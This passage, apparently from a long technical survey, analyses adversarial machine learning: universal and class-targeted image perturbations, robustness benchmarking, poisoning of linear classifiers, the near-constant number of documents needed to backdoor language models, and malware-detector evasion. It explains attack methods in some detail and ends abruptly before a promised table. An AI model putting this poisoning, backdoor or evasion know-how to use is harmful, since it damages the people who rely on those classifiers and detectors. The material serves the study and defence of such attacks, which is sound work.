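Σ w(x) × p(x).

Averaging an attack's success rate over random test images gives every target the same weight, which suits an attacker whose target is effectively a random draw. For a smuggler who must get one specific bag past a scanner, the success rate for that bag matters, and neither the average nor the rate on the hardest cases is a good guide to it. A smuggler who owns several bags can choose the easiest one, so the relevant rate is the highest among them.

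Having even a few targets to choose from helps an attacker a great deal. If the attacker had five independent candidates from a population like the 900 attacks, the probability that at least one was of the kind that succeeded eight times out of eight would be 1 − 0.4133⁵, or about 99%. The attacker would still have to recognise it, perhaps by training private copies of the network. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could help attackers find easy targets, but argue that this only saves computation, since an attacker could always have tried several. They advise defenders to protect the images with the lowest EPA first, which also assumes that attackers will choose easy targets.

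Hard targets are more useful for comparing attack algorithms, because several algorithms may succeed nearly every time on easy ones. Defences also need testing on easy targets, because a defence that stopped attacks only on hard images would score well on those but leave the easiest targets unprotected.

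## Image perturbations that work on one input, one class or all inputs

An evasion attack on an image classifier adds a *perturbation*, a small change to the pixel values, to the input image. The perturbation is a grid of numbers the same size as the image, so a researcher can add one made for a picture of a bus to a picture of a cat. Testing it on many images shows whether it works on a single image, on a whole class or on images of any class.

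### Moving a perturbation to other images

This *transplant test* starts with images that the classifier labels correctly, so that existing errors don't count as successes. For each of, say, 100 bus pictures, the researcher computes a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel that picture, then adds it to other bus pictures and to pictures from other classes, and counts the mislabeled images in each group. Random noise of the same size serves as a control. The figures below are invented.

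| Perturbation | Source images misread | Other buses misread | Other classes misread | Attack works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 98% | 4% | 3% | one image |
| Attack B | 97% | 82% | 5% | one class |
| Attack C | 95% | 84% | 81% | nearly all images |
| Random noise | 2% | 2% | 2% | nothing |

The three attacks look almost the same when tested only on their source images. But attack B also works on 82% of the bus images not used to build it and hardly at all on other classes, so it is a class-wide attack even if the attacker only wanted one bus misread.

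The other buses and the other classes need separate columns. If ten classes were equally common and the researcher pooled all the other images, attack B would score 0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.7%, and would look like an attack on one image that occasionally works on others.

A perturbation that works on many images is useful even to an attacker who alters only their own pictures, because they can compute it in advance and add it to images they have never seen. It is also useful to an attacker who can't choose what the classifier sees, such as someone who puts a transparent sticker on a camera lens.

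### One perturbation for all images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built single perturbations that worked on most of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their algorithm starts with an empty perturbation v and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it finds the smallest extra change Δv that pushes the image across the classifier's boundary, and updates

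v ← P(v + Δv),

where P pulls the result back within the size limit. The algorithm passes through the images repeatedly until v changes enough of the labels.

Perturbations built from 10,000 training images, with each pixel value changed by at most 10 on a 255-point scale, changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels on 50,000 new images, depending on the network. These rates were close to those on the training images, so the perturbations generalized beyond the images used to build them. Even a perturbation built from 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

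The researchers also tried each perturbation on networks it was not built for. Some of the results were:

| Built on | Labels changed on VGG-F | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 78.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 53.6% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

A perturbation's success on the network it was built for is a poor predictor of its success on other networks. The VGG-F perturbation had the highest success rate on its own network, but the VGG-19 perturbation did better on other networks.

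These percentages are *fooling ratios*, the share of images whose label changes, not error rates. Suppose a network labels 70% of clean images correctly and has a fooling ratio of 78%. Its accuracy under attack can't be calculated from the fooling ratio alone. It could be anywhere from zero, if every unchanged label is wrong and no error is corrected, to 52%, if every unchanged label is right and every error is corrected. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because a perturbation rarely corrects mistakes.

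A detector with two classes is easier to interpret. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tests a universal perturbation confined to a band of the picture on a detector of AI-generated images. About 35% of the fakes passed as real, although the area under the ROC curve was 0.923. Perturbations made separately for each image reduced the detector's performance more.

### Sparing the other classes

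A universal perturbation makes a classifier fail so often that its users may notice. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for perturbations that make the classifier fail only on chosen classes.

Building a perturbation only from images of the chosen classes does not guarantee that it will affect only those classes. In a test on five classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a perturbation built this way reduced accuracy by 63.2 percentage points on those five classes and by 53.7 points on the other 95.

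Their own method gives the two groups separate objectives. Half of the images in each training step come from the chosen classes, and the perturbation is trained to lower the score of each image's current label until another label scores higher. The other half come from the remaining classes, and the perturbation is trained to preserve their current labels. On the same five classes, this reduced the damage to the remaining classes to 17.3 points, but it also reduced the intended damage to 48.8.

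| Dataset and network | Chosen classes | Drop on chosen classes (points) | Drop on other classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 5 of 10 | 81.5, from 90.9% | 10.2, from 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 5 of 100 | 49.0, from 65.2% | 16.5, from 70.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 3 kinds of aircraft | 78.7, from 86.0% | 16.1, from 78.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 3 kinds of space object | 20.0, from 56.7% | 18.5, from 71.6% |

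The last row shows no clear selectivity. If the test used ImageNet's standard 50 images per class, the chosen group had 150 images, so a gap of 1.5 points amounts to about two images.

The aircraft attack is much more selective. But if the perturbation were applied to every image in the standard set of 50,000, most of the new errors would still fall outside the chosen group, as with the poisoned CIFAR-10 clusters. There would be about 8,000 new errors on other images and 118 among the 150 aircraft.

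A perturbation can also become less selective when applied to another network. The ResNet-152 aircraft perturbation lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 54.7 points on aircraft and 25.4 points on other classes, so the gap between the two groups was half that on ResNet-152.

In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared perturbations made for one image, one class or all images, using microscope images of nine tissue types. The classifier used features from UNI2-h, a large network trained on such images, and was 97.37% accurate without an attack.

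| Perturbation built for | Accuracy on images used to build it | Accuracy on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| one image | 0% | 95.00% |
| one tissue type | 1.42% | 29.80% (same type) |
| all tissue types | 14.10% | 12.27% |

The narrower perturbations did more damage to the images they were built for and less to new ones. Guessing among nine equally common types would give 11% accuracy, so the universal perturbation left the classifier barely better than chance. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. However, the pixel limit for the universal attack was 20, twice the limit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, so the two results don't show which networks are more fragile. The universal perturbation was also designed to disrupt the network's features, whereas the narrower ones were designed to maximise the classifier's loss directly.

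The 95.00% in the first row pools unseen images, so it could hide an effect on one class. If the nine types were equally common and the whole 2.37-point fall came from images of the source's own type, accuracy on that type would have fallen by about 21 points. Wang and colleagues report that the perturbations for one tissue type had little effect on the other types, unlike the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues built from the chosen classes only. The two studies used different networks and images, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

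The universal perturbation also worked on networks not used to build it. It lowered accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% with one of them, Virchow2, and from 96.42% to 48.69% with another, Prov-Gigapath.

### Error rates for each class

With more than two classes, each class has its own false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR). For cats, the FNR is the share of cat pictures that the classifier labels as something else, and the FPR is the share of other pictures that it labels "cat".

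Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, divide attacks into those that aim for false positives and those that aim for false negatives. With many classes, every error is both, since a cat labelled "dog" is a false negative for cats and a false positive for dogs. An error-specific attacker, who wants one particular wrong label, therefore raises the false positive rate of that label's class.

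Suppose a test set has 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 trucks. One attacker accepts any wrong label, and another wants every picture labelled "dog". Each cell gives the number of pictures that receive a label.

| True class | Any wrong label: cat / dog / truck | Aimed at "dog": cat / dog / truck |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 / 20 / 20 | 40 / 60 / 0 |
| Dog | 20 / 60 / 20 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Truck | 20 / 20 / 60 | 0 / 60 / 40 |

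The usual summary is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. It is 180/300, or 60%, under both attacks. Under the attack aimed at any wrong label, each class has an FNR of 40% and an FPR of 20%. Under the attack aimed at "dog", the FNR is 60% for cats and trucks and zero for dogs. The FPR for dogs is 120/200, or 60%, and the other two classes have no false positives.

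The dogs also inflate the robust accuracy in the second case, because they already have the label the attacker wants. Without them, the robust accuracy is 40%.

Errors can be concentrated in a few labels even when the attacker has no preference. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbation for GoogLeNet made the network assign most images to a few "dominant labels", perhaps because these labels cover large regions of the space of possible images. Which labels dominate depends on the network. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) adds artificial clouds to aerial photographs. VGG-16 tended to label the altered photographs "intersection", and DenseNet-121 tended towards "sparse residential".

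This is worse on ImageNet because only one test image in 1,000 belongs to each class. At an FPR of 1%, at least nine in ten of the images that the classifier assigned to a class would not belong to it.

An attacker can also choose the inputs and the wrong label. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines a targeted universal perturbation as one that makes a classifier assign the same chosen label to many inputs. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a "double targeted" attack, which makes the classifier assign a chosen wrong label to inputs from one class. Ideally, this raises the FNR of that class and the FPR of the chosen one, and changes little else.

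Robust accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points between classes in experiments by Benz and colleagues, cited in *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026). *GF-Score* itself compares 17 CIFAR-10 models without attacking them. It uses each model's confidence in the right label to compute a lower bound on the size of the change an attacker would need, then averages that bound over each class.

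Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 models and dogs in the other four. Automobiles had the highest score in ten. In the Augustin2020 model, the average was 0.488, but cats scored 0.218 and automobiles 0.652. Shah and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from the images themselves, since cats and dogs look alike.

They also conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, because the gap between the best and worst class tends to grow with the average score. That conclusion depends on the measure of inequality. In their results, the five models with the highest average scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients, which measure inequality relative to the average. The weakest classes in these models score far below the strongest, but are still better protected than the same classes in most of the other models.

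These scores cannot replace attacking each class. Augustin2020 has the second-highest average of the 17, but only the thirteenth-highest robust accuracy under attack.

### Comparing two attacks on one model

Two attacks on the same model are comparable only if the researcher runs both on the same images. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so two equally strong attacks could easily appear to differ if tested on separate samples.

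The attacks also need the same limit on the perturbation, measured in the same way. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value, while an ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ℓ0 limit caps how many values the attacker may alter, and an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. A model that resists small changes across the whole image may fail when an attacker alters a few pixels by a large amount.

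The two attacks being compared also have to share the same goal, because forcing one particular wrong label is harder than causing any error. A researcher can still aim at each likely wrong label in turn, as long as any misclassification counts as a success for both attacks.

Each attack also needs enough search steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortened a standard test from 100 steps to 40 and left out one of its component attacks. The models' robust accuracy was about half a point higher than their published scores. Scores from the shortened test can be compared fairly with each other, but not with those in the public ranking. In the ranking data that Shah and colleagues reproduce, the second and third models are only 0.11 points apart.

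Finally, the attack must suit the defence. Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel affects the classifier's loss. Some defences make the gradient uninformative without removing the perturbations that fool the model, so a standard attack fails and the model looks robust. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how stronger attacks later broke many such defences. In a checklist summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to adapt attacks to the defence, try several kinds and check that each search has converged.

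When these last two conditions aren't met, measured robust accuracy can only be too high, because an image still counts as correctly classified if the attack misses a perturbation that would cause an error.

### The standard test in 2026

Most researchers use *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and one alters square patches using only the classifier's output. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack is used in the public ranking *RobustBench*. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described it as the standard tool.

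The fixed design prevents researchers from weakening the test by choosing poor settings. It also means that nobody adapts the attacks to a particular defence, so a model may score highly either because it is strong or because the attacks don't suit it.

RobustBench also ranks models at one limit, such as 8 out of 255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10. Biggio and Roli had already recommended plotting accuracy against attack strength, since the more accurate of two classifiers may deteriorate faster. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, do this with attacks that search for the smallest successful change d(x) to each image x. For any limit ε, robust accuracy is then

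ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε,

counting images that the model misreads without any change as d(x) = 0. A single run therefore gives the whole curve.

The order of the models changed considerably along these curves. Under ℓ2 limits, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ limits, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. But only one pair of models was observed swapping places under ℓ∞ above the usual limit. Most of the ℓ∞ reordering therefore seems to occur at smaller limits, where the ranking approaches a ranking by accuracy on unperturbed images. This makes the ℓ∞ reordering a weaker objection to RobustBench than the number of moves suggests.

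Scionis and colleagues also measured how close AutoAttack comes to the best result from a large pool of attacks, where 100% means matching the best attack on every image. On 13 models kept aside for testing, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% under ℓ∞ limits and between 93.7% and almost 100% under ℓ2 limits. The researchers' own combination of attacks did at least as well on ten of the 13 models under ℓ∞ and on 12 under ℓ2.

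The ℓ∞ differences were mostly well under one point. The researchers also ran AutoAttack at only ten limits per model and drew straight lines between the results, which could account for some of the smallest gaps. AutoAttack is therefore still a good test for ℓ∞ perturbations, but it has more room for improvement under ℓ2.

Both tests search for a separate perturbation for each image. A perfect search would do at least as much damage as any universal perturbation within the same limit, because it could always choose that perturbation. If the search was good enough, high robust accuracy therefore means that the classifier also resists universal attacks within that limit. When robust accuracy is low, only a transplant test can show whether a universal or class-wide attack would succeed.

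## The same poisoning attack on different datasets

A poisoning attack can ruin a classifier trained on one dataset and barely affect one trained on another, even with the same learning method and attacker budget. Researchers have studied this most closely for indiscriminate poisoning of *linear classifiers*, in which the attacker tries to make the overall error as high as possible. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

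### How the attack works

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a contest between an attacker and a defender. The attacker sees the clean training data and adds a number of poisoned examples equal to a fixed share of it, at most 3% in the paper's experiments. The defender removes examples that look unusual and trains on the rest.

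The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM). Write y = +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative, and s for the score that the classifier gives an input, with the threshold at zero. Training minimises the average *hinge loss*,

max(0, 1 − y × s),

plus a penalty on large weights. The loss is zero for inputs well inside the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily with distance on the wrong side. One mislabelled example with a loss of 100 therefore counts as much as 100 clean examples with a loss of 1.

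An attacker who could place examples anywhere could change the classifier at will with a few very distant ones. The data and the defender's filter prevent this by limiting where examples can go. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, for instance, and word counts must be whole numbers. Koh and colleagues tested five filters, each of which discarded 5% of the examples in each class. One removed examples far from their class average, and another removed those far from their nearest neighbours.

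Finding the most harmful examples within these limits is hard because each candidate set leads to a different trained classifier. One method, the *influence attack*, estimates how moving a poisoned example would change the trained classifier's loss on the test set, then moves the example in the direction that increases that loss most. A faster method first chooses a bad classifier, then looks for examples that would make training produce it. On the Enron spam dataset, the influence attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, and the faster method took 27 seconds.

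Koh and colleagues also proved that an attacker can damage an SVM as much with copies of just two examples, one per class, as with any larger assortment, provided the limits define a convex set. The copies also get past the nearest-neighbour filter, because each one has close neighbours.

### Results at 3% poison

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four of the strongest known attacks against SVMs without a filter. The table gives the highest error that any of the four caused. The last column gives results from Koh and colleagues, who measured each attack against the filter that limited it most.

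| Dataset | Classes | Error without a filter, clean → poisoned | Error with a filter, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | spam, legitimate mail | 2.9% → 34.8% | 2.9% → 23.7% |
| Enron without borderline messages | spam, legitimate mail | 0.2% → 33.3% | not tested |
| IMDB | positive, negative film reviews | not tested | 11.9% → 29.2% |
| Dogfish | photographs of dogs, fish | 0.8% → 8.7% | 1.3% → 8% |
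| MNIST 4–9 | handwritten 4s, 9s | 4.3% → 10.9% | not tested |
| Adult | incomes above, below $50,000 | 21.5% → 24.7% | not tested |
| MNIST 6–9 | handwritten 6s, 9s | 0.3% → 3.0% | not tested |
| MNIST 1–7 | handwritten 1s, 7s | 1.2% → 3.6% | 0.7% → little change |

The four attacks usually did similar damage on any one dataset, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of attack. Clean error was a poor predictor of the damage. Enron without its borderline messages had the lowest clean error and the largest rise in error, while Adult had the highest clean error and one of the smallest rises.

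The Dogfish result depends on which images the researchers count. In both studies the attacker could see the test set. Dogfish has few images and many features, and the attacker's poison exploited quirks of those test images. The poisoned classifier misclassified 31.8% of the test images but only 6.5% of the clean training images, so Suya and colleagues took both into account. It is unclear how they reached 8.7%, since pooling the 1,800 training images and 600 test images would give 12.8%. Judged by test error alone, Dogfish would be nearly as vulnerable as Enron.

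### Why some datasets are easier to poison

Suya and colleagues explain the differences with three quantities. All three are measured along the weight vector w of the clean classifier, which is the one direction the classifier uses to tell the classes apart. The score of an input x before the threshold is w·x.

- *Separability* (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, |E[w·x | positive] − E[w·x | negative]|.
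- *Standard deviation* (SD) is the typical spread of scores within a class.
- *Constraint size* (Size) is the highest score that a poisoned example may have minus the lowest. It measures how much room the attacker has.

Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply each quantity by ten without changing any prediction, so the researchers compare ratios. A high Sep/SD means the classes overlap little, and a high Sep/Size means the range available to the attacker is small relative to the gap between the classes.

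| Dataset | Rise in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron without borderline messages | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |

An example with a single feature shows how the three quantities interact. Suppose positives average 1 and negatives average −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The clean classifier flags numbers above 0 and has an error of 15.87%. The attacker may add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, anywhere between −u and u. Suya and colleagues prove that, for this kind of data, the most harmful poison consists of mislabeled points at the two ends, "negative" at u and "positive" at −u.

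If u is small, the poison can only shift the threshold. The largest shift is about 0.075, which raises the error to 15.93%. If u is large enough, training does better by reversing the rule and flagging *low* numbers. Reversal adds 1.61 to the average loss on clean data, but it removes a loss of 1 + u from every poisoned example. It therefore happens when

0.03 × (1 + u) ≥ 1.61,

or when u is at least about 53. The error then jumps to 84.13%.

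Moving the class averages apart to 3 and −3 raises the required u to about 132. Leaving them at 1 and −1 but doubling the standard deviation lowers it to about 45. The classifier is therefore less vulnerable when the classes are farther apart, and more vulnerable when each class is more spread out or the attacker has a larger u.

When u is 53, the attacker's range is 53 times the distance between the class averages. The range is roughly 100 times that distance on Enron and about four times on MNIST 1–7. The comparison is loose because the classifier in the proof has one feature, and only its direction and threshold can vary. A real SVM has thousands of features and can also shrink its weights, which reduces the loss on distant poison.

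### How far the explanation goes

Two experiments on MNIST 1–7 tested the explanation more directly. In one, Suya and colleagues let poisoned images have pixel values up to ten times the real maximum. No real image could have such values, but allowing them gives the attacker a wider range of poisoned images to choose from without changing the clean data. The attack then raised the error by 15.6 points, up from 2.4.

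In the other experiment, they replaced easy digits with copies of borderline ones. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the attack raised error by 8.1 points instead of 2.4. Sep/Size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of separation. But an equal fall in Sep/Size in the pixel experiment brought the rise in error to only 3.6 points, so most of the additional damage in the borderline experiment probably came from the greater overlap between the classes.

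Filters seem to work by limiting which poison points the attacker can use, and they help less when the classes overlap. On Enron, a pair of filters raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD unchanged at 1.18. The poison still raised the error by 25.6 points, compared with 31.9 without the filters. On MNIST 1–7, where the researchers used 10% poison because 3% had so little effect, the filters cut the rise from 7.7 points to 1.0.

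Adult fits the explanation only because of how the researchers measured it. They computed the ratios on inputs that the clean classifier got right, since only those can become new errors. This choice is reasonable, but it removes much of the overlap between the classes. Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45 when all test inputs are included. That is close to Enron's 1.15, although Enron's error rose ten times as much as Adult's. The seven datasets also come from only four sources, since three are pairs of digits and two are versions of Enron. That is too few to show how well the ratios would rank new datasets.

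For general data, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper limit:

poisoned error ≤ clean loss + ε × (loss on the worst permitted example),

where ε is the amount of poison as a share of the clean data. A related calculation put the limit at 20.1% for MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The true worst case could lie anywhere between. The known attacks are certainly not the best possible, because several did less damage on Enron when they had *more* poison, and an optimal attack would never do that. So a small rise in error shows that a dataset resists current attacks, which is weaker than showing that it resists poisoning.

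### Neural networks

Muñoz-González and colleagues presented their 2017 method as the first that could compute poison directly against a neural network. Earlier methods needed a formula for how the finished classifier depends on each training example, which took too much computation for large networks. The newer method works backwards through the training steps instead.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that existing attacks on deep networks were weak and often failed if the attacker could see only the training data. Suya and colleagues cite a stronger attack from 2023, which used 3% poison to reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 81%. That 14-point rise in error is larger than for any of the MNIST pairs.

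The accuracy that defences can guarantee under poisoning is much lower than the accuracy that remains after actual attacks. Suya and colleagues point to a defence that trains 500 separate networks on different parts of CIFAR-10 and combines their votes. When only 0.5% of the training data is poisoned, it cannot guarantee a correct answer on any test image.

Features from a neural network can also protect a linear classifier against poisoning. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate trucks from ships, using features from networks at different stages of training. Better-trained networks separated the classes more clearly and left the attacker less room to place poisoning points, and poisoning did less harm. The pattern was weaker for networks trained without any images of trucks or ships. The correlation between Sep/SD and the rise in error weakened from −0.98 to −0.66, and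 the correlation for Sep/Size weakened from −0.98 to −0.90.

### Absolute rises, ratios and unequal classes

Suya and colleagues rank datasets by the absolute rise in error. They acknowledge that the ratio to the clean error might matter more where security is critical, but leave that for later work. The two measures rank MNIST 6–9 and MNIST 4–9 in opposite orders. Poisoning raises the number of errors per 1,000 digits from 3 to 30 on 6–9 and from 43 to 109 on 4–9. The absolute rise is larger on 4–9 (66 new errors compared with 27), but the ratio is larger on 6–9 (10 compared with about 2.5).

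If every error does the same harm, the absolute rise measures the total harm. The ratio matters more to an operator who has planned for the usual number of errors, such as one who hired three people to correct them and now needs thirty. But when the clean error is tiny, rounding it changes the ratio, as with the missed floods on Abilene. For Enron without borderline messages, the ratio could be anywhere from 130 to 220.

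Overall error causes a different problem when the classes are unequal. Suppose poison raises a detector's false negative rate from 10% to 40% and leaves its false positive rate at 1%. The overall error depends on how many of the test inputs are positives:

| Share of positives | Clean error | Poisoned error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 20.5% | 15.0 |
| 5% | 1.45% | 2.95% | 1.5 |

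The attack makes the detector miss four times as many positives in both rows, but the dataset in the second row looks ten times as resistant. Suya and colleagues call an attack effective only if the rise in error exceeds the share of poison, so at 3% poison the attack in the second row would count as ineffective.

The balance of classes also affects which errors the attack causes. An attacker who maximises overall error gains more from getting the classifier to misclassify inputs from a large class than from a small one. If 95% of inputs are negatives, raising the false positive rate by one point creates 19 times as many errors as raising the false negative rate by one point. The attack with the highest overall error may then cause mostly false positives, so someone trying to get malware past the detector would want different poison. A reader also can't tell from an overall error of 34.8%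 on Enron whether the filter blocks legitimate mail or lets spam through.

### A share or a number of poisoned examples

A poisoning rate of 3% meant 54 images on Dogfish, 124 emails on Enron, 390 images on MNIST 1–7 and 750 reviews on IMDB. On Dogfish, a rate of 0.1%, about two images, raised the test error from 0.8% to 9.5%.

For linear classifiers, the share of poisoned examples is usually a better unit than their number, because training minimises an average over all examples. In the example with one feature, reversal depends on 0.03 × (1 + u), where 0.03 is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. If the defender doubled the clean data, the same number of poisoned examples would be 1.5% of it, and the attacker would need twice as many to have the same effect.

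In language models, by contrast, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor seems to stay nearly constant as the training set grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the number as low as 250.

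A fixed percentage therefore represents a very different attack on a small model and a large one. The figures below assume that every document contains 1,000 tokens. (Real documents vary in length, so their number is an imperfect unit too, as the oversized emails in the SpamBayes attack showed.)

| Training data | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a budget of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 0.0042% | 60 |
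| 260 billion tokens | 0.0001% | 2,600 |

If 250 documents are enough for both models, a test that poisons 0.001% of each model's data would fail on the small model and succeed on the large one. The large model would look more vulnerable only because the attacker had more poisoned documents. Capping poison at 0.001% of the data would still leave the large model exposed, because the cap allows ten times as many documents as the attack needs.

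The survey overgeneralizes from Souly and colleagues' tests of backdoors when it concludes that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. A backdoor's trigger may not appear in any clean document, so adding clean documents does little to make the model unlearn the backdoor. Indiscriminate poisoning has to change the model's answers on ordinary inputs, and clean data directly counteracts that change.

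*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to indiscriminate poisoning of language models. It adds gibberish or text that switches between languages to the training data, then compares how well poisoned and clean models predict clean text. The budget is a share of the data, but the damage from a given share also depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed, so here too the percentage alone is not enough to compare two models.

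Even for backdoors, the number of poisoned examples needed is only approximately constant. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) poisons the examples used to fine-tune finished models and measures how often they then answer "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B did so after training on 500 poisoned examples but not after 400. The minimum seems to depend on the *batch size*, the number of examples the model learns from at each step, which was 128 in this test.

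With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. At a batch size of 128, this happens when the training set exceeds 64,000 examples (128 × 500). In a training set of fixed size, the rate of German answers rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew, and one model trained only on 15,000 poisoned examples never answered in German. Predicting these results would have required knowing both the number and the share of poisoned examples.

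*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports both units for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. It also gives two success rates for each attack, one for a single attempt and one for at least one success in 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the second rate would be 81%.

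## Evading malware detectors at a fixed false positive rate

Lowering a malware detector's threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms, so researchers usually compare detectors at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). They run each detector on harmless files it was not trained on and set its threshold so that, say, 1% of those files score above it.

Comparing detectors without first fixing the false positive rate (FPR) mixes differences in threshold with differences in quality. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) reports detection rates of 97.58%, 97.24% and 96.94% for three detectors, at FPRs of 2.07%, 3.26% and 3.40%. The first detector is better than the others on both rates, but its lead of 0.34 points in detection rate over the second understates the difference. At an FPR of 2.07%, the second would have a higher threshold and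 probably detect less than 97.24% of malware.

The choice of FPR matters too. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) compares three detectors of Windows malware whose areas under the ROC curve are almost equal:

| Detector | Area under the curve | Detection rate at 1% FPR | Detection rate at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | 99.94% | 99.34% | 92.78% |
| MalConv | 99.91% | 99.22% | 86.54% |
| Magic | 99.89% | 99.02% | 89.28% |

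MalConv ranks second at an FPR of 1% and last at 0.1%. Very low FPRs are also hard to set precisely. That test set has 10,000 harmless files, so an FPR of 0.1% allows ten false alarms, and the threshold depends on a handful of unusual files.

### Two detectors, two sets of detected files

Detectors set to the same false positive rate (FPR) still have their own thresholds, and each detects its own set of malware. The usual attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on files detected before the attack, so it can be measured on different files for each detector.

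Suppose detectors A and B have the same FPR and are tested on the same 1,000 malware files. A detects 950 of them, and B detects 600 of those 950. An attacker then alters every file.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 950 | 600 |
| Lost to the attack | 190 | 60 |
| ASR on the detector's own detected files | 20% | 10% |
| Share of all 1,000 files missed after the attack | 24% | 46% |
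| Lost among the 600 files that both detected | 30 | 60 |
| ASR on those 600 files | 5% | 10% |

B looks more robust than A by the usual success rate, although it misses nearly twice as much malware after the attack. The attack makes A miss 190 files it had detected, and 160 of these are among the 350 files that B missed even before the attack. Those 350 files were harder to detect to begin with, and they can't count as attack successes against B because B never detected them.

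Someone choosing between A and B should compare the 24% and 46%, which include both ordinary misses and those the attack causes. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) similarly reports detection rates for detectors of malicious software packages at 1% FPR, on an ordinary test set and on one with altered packages. The success rates on the 600 shared files measure only how well each detector keeps detecting those same files under attack.

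### The common malware set

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) turned the second comparison into a protocol. For each FPR and each month of test data, they found the files that every detector in the study caught at its own threshold. They attacked only this *common malware set*, so every detector's ASR had the same denominator.

AdvDA is a detector that converts Windows programs into images and retrains regularly to keep up with new malware. One study compared the original with eight versions trained further on attacked examples. Each version adapted to one month's files and was tested on the next month's, in five such windows from August to December 2024, at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

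The researchers used two attacks. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) has full access to the detector and slightly changes every pixel of the image. MalGuise, the attack from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, uses only the detector's scores and alters the program itself by rerouting some of its internal calls. For five of the nine versions, the table gives averages over all months and false positive rates (FPRs). The last column is an estimate, equal to the clean detection rate multiplied by one minus the MalGuise success rate.

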